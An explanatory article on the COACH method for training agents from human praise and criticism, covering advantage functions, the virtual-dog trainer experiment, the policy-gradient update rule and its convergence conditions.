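# COACH: Learning from Human Feedback Read as an Advantage Estimate

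## How an agent can learn from praise and criticism

Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH, is a method for training an agent, such as a robot or a program, from a person's praise and criticism. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical signal. Usually a programmer writes that signal as a formula, such as the score in a game. With COACH, a person watches the agent and presses "good" or "bad", and the algorithm has to turn each press into a number and use it to change the agent's behaviour.

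How to interpret the number isn't obvious. Pressing "good" might mean that the action was worth something in itself, that it was the right action, or only that it was better than what the robot usually does. COACH assumes the last of these, which takes a few definitions to state exactly.

### A robot at a junction

Suppose a small wheeled robot stands at a junction in a flat and has to reach its charging dock. It can drive straight to the dock, take a detour through a side room, or roll out of the front door. The junction and the side room are *states*, and the moves the robot can make are *actions*. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 10. The detour crosses a rug where the wheels sometimes slip, which subtracts 4 points on average. From the side room, the robot can reach the dock in one more step. Leaving by the front door earns nothing and ends the run. The robot could also turn back from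 the side room to the junction, but we assume for now that it never does.

Later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the dock's 10 points are worth 9 from one step further away.

A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Early in training, say, the robot at the junction drives straight with probability 0.1, takes the detour with probability 0.2 and heads for the door with probability 0.7. The *action value* Q is the discounted future reward to expect after taking a given action and following the policy from then on. For the detour that is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5. The *state value* V is what to expect from simply following the policy, which is the average of the action values weighted by their probabilities: 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.7 × 0 = 2. The *advantage* is the difference:

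$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state. For this clumsy robot, the detour has an advantage of +3. If the robot improves until it drives straight 80 per cent of the time, the detour's advantage drops to −3.5. The detour still leads to the same place and earns the same immediate reward, but the robot's average behaviour is now better. The *optimal advantage*, $A^*$, compares an action with the best possible policy instead, so it is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse.

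| Action at the junction | Q | Early probability | Early advantage (V = 2) | Later probability | Later advantage (V = 8.5) | Optimal advantage (V = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the dock | 10 | 0.1 | +8 | 0.8 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Detour | 5 | 0.2 | +3 | 0.1 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Front door | 0 | 0.7 | −2 | 0.1 | −8.5 | −10 |

(In most tasks Q changes with the policy too. Here it stays put because the robot's later moves are fixed.)

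### Policy gradients and critics

To improve a policy in small steps, the algorithm needs adjustable numbers behind the probabilities. A common choice is the *softmax* policy, which keeps a preference θ for each action in each state and converts preferences into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\theta(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\theta(s,b)}}$$

Preferences of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 produce the early robot's action probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Every action keeps a nonzero probability, and a small change in θ makes a small change in behaviour.

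The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to change θ so that expected reward, J, rises fastest. In the form that Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give, it reads:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

The first factor inside the brackets is the change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. The second determines whether the update makes that change or its reverse, and how strongly. Suppose the early robot takes the detour, which has an advantage of +3, and the step size is 0.1. One update raises the probability of the detour from 20 to about 28 per cent. Most of that increase comes from the door, whose probability falls from 70 to about 62 per cent.

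Using Q instead of A in the formula would give the same update on average. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes in its summary of the method that any term that doesn't depend on the action drops out in expectation. This is because it pushes every action equally and the probabilities must still sum to one. Such a term is called a *baseline*, and V is the usual one. Subtracting it still matters in practice. If a robot rolls out of the door, weighting by Q gives a weight of zero and the robot learns nothing from the mistake, whereas weighting by the advantage gives −2 and immediately makes that action less likely.

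The agent does not know its advantages, of course, and has to estimate them. An *actor-critic* algorithm does this with two parts. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of V, and after each step it yields a *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state the agent reached, so δ measures how much better or worse the step went than expected. Suppose the robot loses no points on half its rug crossings and 8 points on the rest. For a detour by the early robot, δ is then either 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 or −8 + 9 − 2 = −1. These values average to the advantage, 3, and in that sense the temporal-difference error is a noisy estimate of it.

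Advantage estimates built on an approximate critic can be biased (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). In the example, if the critic misjudges the junction itself, the error shifts all three actions equally and acts only as a baseline. But if it rates the side room at 5 instead of 10, the detour's average error becomes −4 + 4.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the algorithm discourages an action that it should encourage.

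### What a press of "good" could mean

A person can watch the robot and give feedback in place of the programmed reward. When the robot takes the detour early in training, the person presses "good" and the algorithm records +1.

The simplest approach is to treat the +1 as a reward and let an ordinary algorithm maximise it. MacGlashan and colleagues cite two cases where this has worked, the control of a prosthetic arm and an agent in an online chat room. But the agent can get stuck in a loop, repeating rewarded actions without finishing the task. Suppose the person presses "good" when the robot enters the side room and again when it docks, and stays silent when it turns back. With γ = 0.9, entering and then docking is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while shuttling between the junction and the side room forever is worth about 5.3, so a robot that maximises praise never docks. *People Teach With Rewards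 and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with a dog whose owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. The owner could break the loop by punishing the backward steps enough to cancel the biscuits. In three sets of experiments, though, Ho and colleagues found that people strongly tend to use rewards and punishments to signal which actions are correct, which can leave such loops in place.

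The problem is worse because people tend to give more praise than criticism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) reviewed records of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or on "mountain car", a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. All but one had given more positive than negative reward in total. Knox and Stone then took models of 19 mountain-car trainers' feedback and ran an algorithm that maximised the predicted praise. With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 models led to the worst possible performance on the task. Knox and Stone caution that the trainers had taught agents that looked only at immediate feedback, and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one. Heavy discounting is one remedy. Knox and Stone (2014) found that making a task continue after the agent reaches the goal, instead of ending there, also reduces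 the problem and in some cases removes it.

Another approach treats each press as a label. "Good" is evidence that the detour is the action the person wants at the junction, and the algorithm looks for the target policy that best explains all the presses so far. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) traces this view to a 2013 method by Griffith and colleagues that uses Bayesian inference to combine such labels with the agent's own learning. Suppose the algorithm starts with the three actions equally likely to be right and an assumed 80 per cent chance that each press is correct. One "good" raises the probability that the detour is right from a third to two thirds. A "bad" for the detour next week returns it to a third. The agent can't accumulate praise as reward, so the loop disappears, but the algorithm has to treat one of the two presses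 as a mistake.

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) first proposed Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, a method that learns to predict the trainer's presses. Knox and Stone (2009) set out the algorithm in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. It keeps a model of the feedback that the person would give to each action in each state. When a press arrives, the algorithm adjusts the model to shrink the difference between the predicted and actual feedback, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It skips the adjustment when the person is silent, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention. It also doesn't add up future feedback, since an attentive person has already weighed the long-term effects before pressing. Knox and Stone later described this as learning with γ = 0, where the model of the reward also gives the action values.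 They suspected, but had not tested, that the function they were modelling is a "moving target", because people raise their standards for praise as the agent improves. TAMER can follow the target by updating its model, but an early "good" for the detour and a later "bad" still push the same prediction in opposite directions.

In COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues propose interpreting a person's feedback as the advantage of an action under the agent's current policy, so its meaning changes as the agent learns. An early "good" for the detour (+3) and a later "bad" (−3.5) can then both be correct, because each is relative to the robot's policy at the time. The algorithm uses the feedback in place of the advantage term A in the policy-gradient formula, so the person replaces the critic and the agent doesn't need to learn a value function. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement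 Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe this step as replacing the temporal-difference error with human feedback. Zero feedback means that the action was about as good as usual, and it leaves the policy unchanged. Praise for a good action should fade as the robot adopts it, as it does for driving straight in the example, from +8 to +1.5 to 0.

COACH depends on people judging each action relative to the robot's current behavior, and MacGlashan and colleagues found some evidence that they do in an experiment with a virtual dog. Judging this way is also difficult for the trainer, because an exact advantage requires knowing the robot's policy, which a person can only estimate from watching.

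### Another method with the same name

The robotics literature has another, unrelated COACH, which stands for Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Its trainers tell the robot which way to change an action, such as steering further left or pushing less hard. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Action Labels to Sets* that such a correction gives a direction but not a size. The algorithm therefore shifts the robot's action a small preset distance in that direction and trains the policy on the result as if it were correct.

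The neural-network versions also share a name. In *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies Based on Deep Neural Networks*, Perez Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020) call their version of the corrective method "Deep COACH", or D-COACH, while Arumugam and colleagues use Deep COACH for their extension of the 2017 algorithm. The methods differ in the form of feedback they use. In Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, the trainer judges what the agent did, whereas in Corrective Advice, the trainer tells the agent to do more or less of something.

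## Training a virtual dog: the experiment behind the method

Several studies before 2017 had found that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns. The advantage reading predicts that praise will fade, but it could also fade because trainers get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether some people would praise and others would punish the same action in the same place, depending on what the agent had done before. Tiredness can't easily explain that difference.

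### Three kinds of dog

They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow goal cell as fast as possible without stepping on the green cells, which stood for grass. A co-author of the study, Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, gives the layout, a grid of two rows and five columns:

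| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | free | free | free | free |
| free | start | grass | grass | goal |

The researchers told participants that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them examples of the behaviour. A bad dog walks straight across the grass and arrives in three steps. A good dog avoids the grass by going up, along the top row and down again, which takes five steps. An alright dog also avoids the grass, but first takes an unnecessary step left into the corner, so it needs seven.

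After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50. Labels along the scale included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats. The slider started at "do nothing", which counted as zero.

Each participant trained one dog for three episodes, an episode being one walk from start to goal. The dog didn't learn from the feedback, because the researchers had programmed all of its moves. In the first two episodes, the dog was bad in the "improving" condition, alright in the "steady" condition and good in the "degrading" condition. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The key measurement was the feedback participants gave to the first step of the third episode, when every dog stepped left into the corner. If people judged that step without regard to the dog's earlier behaviour, the three groups should have given it similar ratings.

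They didn't:

| Condition | Episodes 1 and 2 | Episode 3 | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |
| Steady | alright | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01 (two-sided) |
| Degrading | good | alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05 (one-sided) |

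The tests in the last column are Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which check whether responses lean to one side of zero. A Kruskal–Wallis test found a difference among the three groups (p < 0.01). The improving group differed from each of the other two in pairwise Mann–Whitney tests corrected for multiple comparisons (p < 0.01 for both). The steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably.

Wang compares this kind of feedback to school grades, because a student who usually gets a C is happy with a B but a student with an A+ average is not. Animal trainers learn to give feedback this way. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysis manuals recommend praising a mediocre action while it is still an improvement, then punishing it once the animal can do better. The people in the experiment seem to have done something similar without being taught to.

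The difference between the groups is better established than the claim that the improving dog earned praise. A Z of 1.71 passes the researchers' planned one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09. Responses in the improving group were also divided. Their median was 24 but their mean was only 9.8, so the lower half must have averaged about −4 or less, which means some people punished the step even though it was an improvement. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it's hard to judge how precise the averages are. Because the researchers told people which kind of dog they had, the word "bad" may have lowered expectations as much as the two walks across the grass did.

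### Is the feedback an advantage?

The experiment is good evidence that people's feedback depends on more than the state and the action, but MacGlashan and colleagues didn't directly test whether it matches the advantage. The comparison below is a reading of their published figures, not an analysis from the paper.

Suppose each step earns a reward of −1 and each grass cell adds another −5, with no discounting. The bad route then has a value of −13, the alright route −7 and the good route −5. Suppose a dog that steps left then finishes the alright route, so the step's action value is −7 in every condition. The advantage over the dog's earlier behaviour is −7 minus the value of the route it used to take. The optimal advantage is −7 minus the value of the best route.

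| Condition | Value of earlier route | Advantage over earlier behaviour | Optimal advantage | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | −13 | +6 | −2 | 9.8 |
| Steady | −7 | 0 | −2 | −18.3 |
| Degrading | −5 | −2 | −2 | −10.8 |

Points and slider units aren't the same, so only the signs and the order can be compared. Any grass penalty above 2 gives the same signs.

The optimal advantage can't explain the improving group's positive feedback. It is −2 in all three conditions, and because it is never positive, an agent trained on it would receive only negative feedback or none. The advantage over earlier behaviour has the right sign for the improving and degrading groups, but it predicts zero feedback from the steady group and the most negative feedback from the degrading group. The steady group's feedback was clearly negative, with the lowest mean of the three. Its difference from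 the degrading group could easily be noise, but its difference from zero is harder to dismiss because it has the strongest test result in the table.

The improving condition also departs slightly from a strict advantage, which uses one policy both for what the dog usually achieves and for what it will do after the step. Participants had never seen a bad dog in the corner, so they had not seen what it would do from there. If it turned round and crossed the grass, the step left would only add two steps to its usual route, and the advantage would be −2. If the dog had switched to the alright route for good, its state value would already be −7 and the advantage would be zero. To get +6, the trainer has to compare the dog's new route with its old one, which is a natural way to judge improvement but involves two policies.

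### What the trainer compares with

The improving group therefore seems to have praised the dog for doing better than it had recently, while the steady group seems to have criticised it for falling short of the target. Participants knew the target was the fastest route that avoided the grass, and the dog was wasting two steps. People may well use both standards, praising a dog that has just stopped doing something bad and criticising one that has settled for a mediocre route. This would also fit the divided responses in the improving group, though we can't tell from the averages whether individuals mixed the standards or different people used different ones.

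Wang suggests that trainers may also give negative feedback to unchanged behaviour because they are disappointed to see no progress. This could easily have happened in the steady condition, where participants had already rated the same leftward step twice and the dog had ignored any scolding. They may have been comparing the dog with where it should have been by then. Wang also accepts that the advantage function can't perfectly represent human feedback, which is richer and sometimes unpredictable.

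How learners interpret feedback also depends on what they think the teacher expects of them. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research on a "praise/criticism paradox". When learners believed that a teacher didn't know their ability, they took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. When they believed that the teacher did know, the pattern reversed. Ho and colleagues suggest modelling this by letting feedback depend both on whether the action was correct and on how competent the teacher thinks the learner is.

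The researchers' own experiments with virtual dogs fit neither kind of advantage exactly. In one of them, 41 people trained a dog over 13 short "game days". The dog improved for four days and then followed the correct route perfectly for seven. Praise for the correct steps along the way fell by about 0.05 a day on a scale from −1 to 1, but was still clearly positive on the twelfth day, with a fitted intercept of 0.43. A literal advantage would have dropped to zero once the dog took the correct step every time, and the optimal advantage of a correct step is zero from the start. The lasting praise looks more like a label meaning "correct" that people apply less generously as they get used to the dog's success. In the earlier paper *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues interpret such a decline as some trainers trying to "wean" the learner off rewards. Their simple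 model of feedback as a sign of correctness doesn't fully explain the decline, and they suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

The standard people use to judge an action may matter less to COACH than one would think. If a disappointed trainer takes 18 points off every action at the starting cell, the deduction acts as a baseline and the average update stays the same, though individual updates may be noisier. COACH needs the *differences* between actions in the same state to be right. The dog experiment can't check these differences because it compares ratings of a single action. It mainly varies the behaviour that people compare the action with, and COACH can still work if that standard is wrong.

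A shifting standard is more of a problem for TAMER, because each press corrects only the prediction for the action just judged and leaves the others out of date. So the experiment is stronger evidence against methods that assume a fixed standard than it is that the advantage exactly describes people's feedback.

### Judging a policy from the outside

Trainers can't "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it, and watching a few episodes doesn't reveal much about its policy. A dog that takes the alright route 70 per cent of the time will take it in two consecutive episodes about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and a participant who sees this can't tell from those episodes whether the dog always goes that way.

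People can still form a good overall impression. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people watched a dog improve over several days and rated its ability and its improvement after each day. The dog chose the best action with a probability the researchers had set in advance. Ability ratings followed that probability very closely, with an average correlation of 0.95. Improvement ratings followed the daily changes much more loosely, with an average correlation of 0.44. The 13-day experiment gave similar figures (0.93 and 0.49). The earlier paper, which first reported the 37-person experiment, gave a correlation of 0.85 for improvement, so the improvement figure is less certain than the ability figure. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more actions to judge improvement than to judge ability.

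If trainers know how far the dog is from perfect but are less sure how much it has changed since yesterday, it is easier for them to compare it with the target than with its earlier behaviour. Even a good estimate of the dog's overall ability is not an advantage, which requires a separate judgement of each action in each state.

Arumugam and colleagues have their agent always take its most probable action, because random switching between actions makes it hard for a trainer to give accurate feedback. But the trainer then cannot tell an agent that prefers an action by 51 per cent to 49 from one that is almost certain, and may stop praising an action that the agent has barely learned.

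### Why praise tapers off

Tiredness is a poor explanation of the dog experiment's results. At one rating per step, the improving group had given 6 ratings before the critical step, the degrading group 10 and the steady group 14. A tired participant would presumably leave the slider in the middle, but the steady group's median was −23.5, about as far from zero as the improving group's 24.

That doesn't rule out tiredness as one reason feedback declines over a longer session, as it also did when Arumugam and colleagues' trainers taught agents in the video game Minecraft. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues had participants train TAMER agents to play Tetris. Some agents played as usual, while others chose worse moves more often as the trainer's feedback became less frequent. If trainers give less feedback only because they are tired, worse play shouldn't make them give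 more.

Across all participants, Knox and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people gave feedback to misbehaving and ordinary agents. They then looked only at people who had trained their agents well, since deliberately bad moves don't stand out when an agent plays badly anyway. In this subset, the 10 trainers of misbehaving agents gave feedback more often than the 16 trainers of ordinary ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This hints that how often people give feedback depends on the agent's behaviour and not only on how much time has passed.

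Ho and colleagues found weak evidence for the opposite view. They asked 180 people to train dogs controlled by six versions of learning algorithms, some of which learned the full task much better than others. Feedback for the intermediate steps changed over the days, but the change did not detectably depend on the algorithm. If trainers were following each dog's progress closely, one might expect some difference. But all the algorithms learned to keep the dog on the path, so trainers may have had little difference to notice on these steps.

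Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) note that silence can also be a deliberate signal, whose meaning depends on the trainer's teaching strategy. COACH leaves the policy unchanged whatever the silence means. This does little harm if the dog is doing fine, but if the trainer is withholding praise to show that the dog did something wrong, the dog gets no correction.

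## The COACH update rule and its convergence argument

COACH multiplies each feedback signal by a gradient, so silence, which is recorded as zero, does not change the policy. MacGlashan and colleagues derive this update rule from the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

### Deriving the rule

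In the theorem, the policy gradient is a sum over states and actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d^{\pi}(s) \sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)$$

The weight d(s) is a discounted count of the agent's visits to state s, in which a visit at step t counts as γ^t. The inner sum adds up the change in each action's probability multiplied by that action's value.

The gradient has no separate term for the change in which states the agent visits, even though changing the policy changes them. Differentiating the value of a state gives two parts. One comes from the changed action probabilities in that state, and the other from the changed value of the next state, discounted by γ. The second part splits in the same way at each later state. Repeating this expansion leaves only terms of the first kind, one for every state the agent reaches, discounted by when the agent reaches it. The weight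 d(s) adds up these discounted visits to each state s.

An agent can't compute these sums, because it is in one state at a time and takes one action there. If it visits states in proportion to d(s), the outer sum takes care of itself. In the inner sum, actions that the policy prefers would count too often, so the algorithm divides by their probability:

$$\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right]$$

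The fraction is the same thing as ∇ log π, the form used earlier. In this notation, a baseline v(s) drops out of the average as follows:

$$\sum_a v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

MacGlashan and colleagues then put the trainer's signal f where the critic's estimate would go:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f] = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - v(s)$$

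The step size is α, and v can be any function of the state. With v = V the feedback is the advantage, and with v = 0 it is the action value. Both satisfy the condition, so the convergence argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Sutton and colleagues make a similar point about learned critics, which need to get the relative values of the actions right in each state but not their absolute values. The case for the advantage is based instead on how people and animal trainers behave.

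### Three actions worth 0, 4 and 10

In a preprint of the 2017 paper, MacGlashan and colleagues analyse an agent that already behaves perfectly in every state but one, where it has three actions. Its later behaviour is fixed, so the values of these actions are fixed too. Suppose they are 0, 4 and 10.

| Action | Q | Early probability | Early advantage (V = 1.1) | Later probability | Later advantage (V = 8.6) |
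|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.05 | −8.6 |
| Middling | 4 | 0.15 | +2.9 | 0.15 | −4.6 |
| Best | 10 | 0.05 | +8.9 | 0.8 | +1.4 |

MacGlashan and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that advantage feedback reproduces three strategies from behaviour analysis. One is *diminishing returns*, the fading of praise described earlier. Praise for the best action falls from 8.9 for the clumsy agent to 1.4 for the skilled one, and it reaches zero when the agent always takes that action, because V then equals the action's Q. The trainer can therefore taper off praise without having to declare training finished. Criticism of the worst action instead grows from 1.1 to 8.6, although the skilled agent seldom takes that action.

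With *differential feedback*, the size of the signal depends on the size of the improvement. Early on, the best action receives about three times as much praise as the middling one, so the agent can learn which change matters most.

For the third strategy, *policy shaping*, the manuals advise trainers to praise mediocre actions at first and criticize them later. (Griffith and colleagues' Bayesian algorithm of the same name is different.) The middling action's advantage falls from +2.9 to −4.6, changing sign when V passes 4. The strategy gives the trainer something to praise before the agent has found the best action, which is especially useful when there are too many possible policies to search through.

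### What one update does

With a softmax policy, when the agent takes action a and receives feedback f, the update raises the preference for a by αf(1 − π(a)) and lowers the preference for each other action b by αfπ(b). The table gives these changes for the early policy, in multiples of α.

| Action taken | Probability | Feedback | Change for worst | Change for middling | Change for best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
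| Worst | 0.8 | −1.1 | −0.22 | +0.165 | +0.055 |
| Middling | 0.15 | +2.9 | −2.32 | +2.465 | −0.145 |
| Best | 0.05 | +8.9 | −7.12 | −1.335 | +8.455 |
| Average | | | −0.88 | +0.435 | +0.445 |

Each average is the action's probability times its advantage, for example 0.8 × −1.1 = −0.88. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) give the general version in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, which also multiplies this product by the state's weight.

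The best and middling actions get almost the same average push, because the best action earns far more praise but the agent takes it only a third as often. The middling action starts with more probability, so it gains more at first. If the agent repeats the average update with a step size of 0.2, the middling action's probability rises from 15 to about 46 per cent after seven updates. By then V is about 4.6, so feedback on the middling action has turned negative. After twelve updates the probabilities are roughly 6, 14 and 81 per cent, close to the later policy in the first table. Policy shaping therefore happens when the trainer reports advantages and the agent follows the gradient, without the trainer having to plan a detour through the middling action.

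A real learner gets one row of the table at a time, so its updates are noisier, and the baseline matters a lot. Suppose a generous trainer adds 20 to every signal. The worst action then earns +18.9. The agent takes it four times in five, and each time its preference rises by 3.78α. The average change is still −0.88α, but only because rare large decreases outweigh the frequent increases. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compares baselines that produce equally noisy gradients and finds that the more negative one makes a policy commit to one action sooner. Subtracting a negative baseline amounts to adding praise, so an overly generous trainer may make an agent commit too early. That could be a real concern, because people praise much more than they criticise.

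### What the 2017 paper claims

MacGlashan and colleagues state in their abstract that COACH "converges to a local optimum". In the body of the paper they write that this "follows trivially" if the trainer gives feedback equal to Q, and that feedback equal to the advantage also results in convergence. They don't give a separate proof but rely on Sutton and colleagues. Spelled out, the argument needs the following:

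- Feedback has to equal Q − v(s) on average, for the policy the agent has at that moment. Occasional wrong presses cancel out, but a steady bias doesn't. If the trainer always overrates the middling action by 7, it looks worth 11 and the agent learns to prefer it to the best one.
- The agent has to draw its actions from the policy it is updating. An agent that always takes its most probable action, like the one Arumugam and colleagues trained, breaks this condition. In the example it would start by taking only the worst action, and the preference for the middling action would rise three times as fast as the preference for the best (0.165 against 0.055).
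- States have to count in proportion to their discounted visits. With γ = 0.9, a visit at step 10 should count about 0.35 times as much as one at the start. The COACH update contains no such factor, a gap that Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) address in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*.
- The policy has to be differentiable, so that small changes in θ make small changes in the probabilities. Sutton and colleagues also require bounded second derivatives and bounded rewards. The softmax policy meets the conditions on the policy.
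- The step sizes have to shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on qualifies. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 shrinks too fast, because its sum never exceeds 2 and the agent may run out of steps before it arrives.

A programmer can arrange most of these conditions, but not the first. The theorem describes what the update does with suitable feedback. Whether people give such feedback is an empirical question, and the dog experiment only partly supports the idea that they do.

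There is also a gap between the theorem and the algorithm. Sutton and colleagues prove convergence for updates that use the full sums over states and actions, whereas COACH uses one sampled action at a time. Sampling adds noise, and convergence proofs usually handle persistent noise by shrinking the steps at a carefully chosen rate, as *Small steps no more* (2025) explains in its review of earlier results. The gap looks repairable because the samples are correct on average, but the 2017 paper gives only a sketch of a proof, without some of the conditions.

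COACH doesn't need some of the original theorem's conditions. Sutton and colleagues had to restrict the form of the learned critic so that its errors wouldn't bias the gradient. COACH has no learned critic, so it doesn't need that restriction, provided that the person's feedback is right on average.

### Local and global optima

Sutton and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the gradient shrinks to zero. A point where the gradient is zero is a *stationary point*. It may be a *local optimum*, where no small change to the parameters improves the policy, a *global optimum*, where no change of any size does, or a *saddle point*, which is a peak in some directions and a valley in others. Sutton and colleagues call the result a "locally optimal policy", and MacGlashan and colleagues follow them. Shah and colleagues more carefully describe the same kind of convergence as reaching local optima or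 saddle points.

A softmax policy with a separate parameter for every action in every state does better than "local optimum" suggests. In the three-action example, the gradient is zero only if every action's probability times its advantage is zero. That can't happen, because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero and the three advantages can't all be zero, so the agent has no suboptimal local optimum to get stuck at. It can still get stuck for a long time on a plateau. If the agent takes the worst action 99.8 per cent of the time and each of the others 0.1 per cent, its value is 0.014 out of a possible 10, yet the average push towards the best action is about 45 times smaller than under the early policy.

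Agarwal and colleagues proved that the agent eventually leaves such plateaus. The value of every state converges to the best possible value if the agent follows the exact gradient with a small enough fixed step size and every state has some chance of being the starting state. They first show that the values never fall, so they must converge. They then suppose that some action still has a positive advantage in the limit. Since the gradient has vanished, the probability of that action must have shrunk to zero, which requires some preferences to grow without limit. They show that this can't happen, given how gradient ascent changes the preferences.

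The condition on starting states is hard to meet for a robot that always begins in the same place. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds without it, and they point out that an agent that rarely reaches the reward gets almost no gradient. A trainer who gave the exact advantage as feedback would have the same problem. Suppose a task takes ten correct moves in a row, any mistake ends the attempt, and the agent gets each move right with probability 0.25. After a correct first move, it finishes about four times in a million. If finishing is worth 10, the advantage of that first move is about 0.00003, so the trainer would give almost no feedback. A human trainer would probably say "good" anyway, which departs from the theory but would help the agent learn.

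Convergence can also take far too long to be useful. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, showed that with exact gradients the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, so halving the shortfall takes about twice as many updates. But the constant depends on how small the probability of the best action ever gets, and it can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of states with at most three actions in each. The number of updates a key state needs is at least roughly the number needed two key states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one key state takes 1,000 updates, the key state two later takes at least about 32,000, and the one two after that at least about 5.6 million. The chain was designed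 to be hard, but no human trainer would give feedback that many times.

These results all assume exact gradients. For sampled updates, *Small steps no more* proves that in a single state, with no ties between the actions' average rewards, the plain softmax update finds the best action with probability 1 at any fixed step size. This covers COACH in one state when the feedback is a noisy version of Q. It does not directly cover advantage feedback, which shifts as the policy changes. The plain update makes smaller changes as one action's probability nears 1, so it never stops trying the other actions altogether. The *natural* policy gradient, which rescales the update to speed up learning, can get stuck on a bad action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the state value V prevents this, and attributes the effect to less aggressive updates rather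 than less noise.

### When actions share parameters

Most useful policies, including neural networks, don't have a separate parameter for every action in every state. Changing one probability then changes others, and true local optima can appear. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one state, four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, and only two parameters. From some starting points, exact gradient ascent settles on the action worth 8, because every path from there to the action worth 9 first lowers the expected reward. With a slightly different link between parameters and actions, the agent reaches the action worth 9 from any starting point.

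*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example of how this could make COACH fail even with a perfect trainer. An agent moves between a left and a right state, and a single parameter sets its probability of choosing "right" in both. The agent loses 2 points when it switches states, 1 when it stays on the left and none when it stays on the right. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left 60 per cent of the time. On average, it loses a discounted total of 1.2 points if it always chooses "right" and 5.4 if it always chooses "left".

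Now suppose that the agent almost always chooses "left" and tries "right" once from the left state. It receives a reward of −2 for moving to the right state and another −2 for moving back immediately afterwards. Its discounted return is −6.8, compared with −5 for staying in the left state. The advantage is therefore −1.8, and the trainer correctly criticises the move. Choosing "right" in the right state has an advantage of +1.2, but the agent is rarely there to receive praise for it. If its probability of choosing "right" starts below about 0.32, small exact updates lead it to always choose "left", however accurate the trainer's feedback is.

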